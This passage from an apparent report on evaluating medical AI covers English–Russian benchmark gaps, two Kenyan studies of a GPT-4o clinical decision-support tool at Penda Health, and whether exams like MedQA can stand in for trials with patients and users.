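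Only MedNLI and RuMedNLI allow a direct comparison between languages. MedNLI tests inference from patients' histories, and RuMedNLI is a complete Russian translation of it. All 95 models did better in English. That fits the language gaps in GlobMed and HealMed, but translation may again account for part of the difference.

### Two studies in Kenyan clinics

The best field evidence comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic records. While the clinical officer types, GPT-4o checks the notes and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the officer must read but may overrule.

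*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool in the same 15 clinics. It reports 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579. Independent physicians reviewed the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. The published figures imply diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 48% and 55%.

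Patients did not report a clear benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. The reviewing physicians saw only the notes, which could improve without any change in care if the tool prompted an officer to write down a symptom they had already asked about. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians.

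A randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The University of Birmingham calls it one of the first randomised trials worldwide to test whether generative AI improves patient outcomes. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

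Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reverses the direction of the difference because clinics contributed very unequal numbers of patients to the two groups. One provided 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the control group. The plausible effect ranges from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients, so a large benefit is unlikely and a small one is possible.

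Other results were more favourable. Reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. The model cost four cents per patient, and antibiotic spending fell by 15 cents. Reviewers also rated 92% of 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. They found no serious harm caused by the tool, though the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

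Individual patients may have benefited even if average outcomes barely changed. Njeri, a clinician, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her spot a child's condition she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery.

Some of the benefit was lost because clinicians didn't always follow good advice. In the trial, they followed 20% of the reviewed alerts fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all, and experts considered their decision unjustified in 72% of cases. Kucharski describes another Kenyan analysis of almost 1,500 visits in which 99% of the AI's recommendations agreed with local guidelines. Clinicians ignored just over 60% of its suggestions for editing their notes. When they did act, they were more likely to adopt harmful recommendations than beneficial ones, so a model's accuracy is little guide to how well clinicians will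 use its advice.

Penda's experience also suggests that results depend on more than the choice of model. Its staff added Kenyan guidelines to the tool's instructions, stopped it from recommending tests that the clinics don't offer, and cut the average response time to under three seconds. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left only slightly fewer serious problems uncorrected than those without it. The difference grew after Penda introduced coaching and showed clinicians how they compared with their colleagues. Penda had also decided that speed mattered more than the extra ability of reasoning models, so it would not have chosen the model with the highest MedQA score first.

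### Trials in other languages

The Kenyan studies don't test AI in Swahili, because patients never saw the tool and the officers presumably typed their notes in English. A good result in Nairobi is evidence about how American AI performs in African clinics, but not about whether a chatbot can understand patients' own words.

There seem to be few randomised trials in languages other than English. Agweyu and colleagues cite a pilot trial in Japan in which a language model drafted notes for clinicians to check. The notes were better than those clinicians wrote alone, with no loss of accuracy or efficiency. This is encouraging for Japanese, but the trial measured documents, not patients' health, and models already do well on exams in Japanese. Such trials would add most in Zulu, Yoruba and Wolof, where the gaps are large.

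Korom and colleagues obtained approval to study one tool in named clinics in Kenya from the Ministry of Health, the Digital Health Agency, Nairobi County and a research ethics committee, and a national science commission licensed the research. Approval this specific is close to the idea of readiness for a stated use and place. Bean and colleagues want regulators to go further and treat tests with human users as a foundation for judging any system that the public converses with.

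### The case for exams as a first screen

A test has construct validity if it measures the quality that people use it to judge. A driving theory test is a valid measure of knowledge of the rules, but not of the ability to park. Likewise, anyone who uses MedQA to judge clinical skill should first show that its scores correlate with that skill. Kim and Yoon's correlations support using MedQA to judge medical knowledge and some kinds of diagnosis, but give much less support for using it to judge information extraction or the management of a patient over time.

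More realistic cases don't fully solve the problem if each one ends after a single answer. *A clinical environment simulator for dynamic AI evaluation* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that static datasets miss the cascading effects of healthcare decisions. An unnecessary scan, for instance, delays the patient's treatment and keeps someone else waiting for the scanner.

The main reply, from Wu and colleagues, is that clinical trials are slow and expensive and can't cover every use of every model, so benchmarks remain essential for narrowing down the candidate models. This is a good argument for using MedQA to reject weak models, though not for skipping the later tests.

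Some of those later tests also take less time or money than the reply suggests. Johri and colleagues estimate that CRAFT-MD can run 10,000 conversations in two to three days, with about 16 hours of expert checking, whereas having people play the patients and do all the grading would take about 1,150 hours. The Oxford researchers paid their participants £2.25 each, about £3,000 in total, and found a failure that neither MedQA nor simulated users had predicted. Measuring effects on health is far more expensive. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients. A hospital that wants to offer a chatbot in Zulu could start with a study like the Oxford one, using Zulu-speaking participants and scenarios written by doctors who practise in the language.
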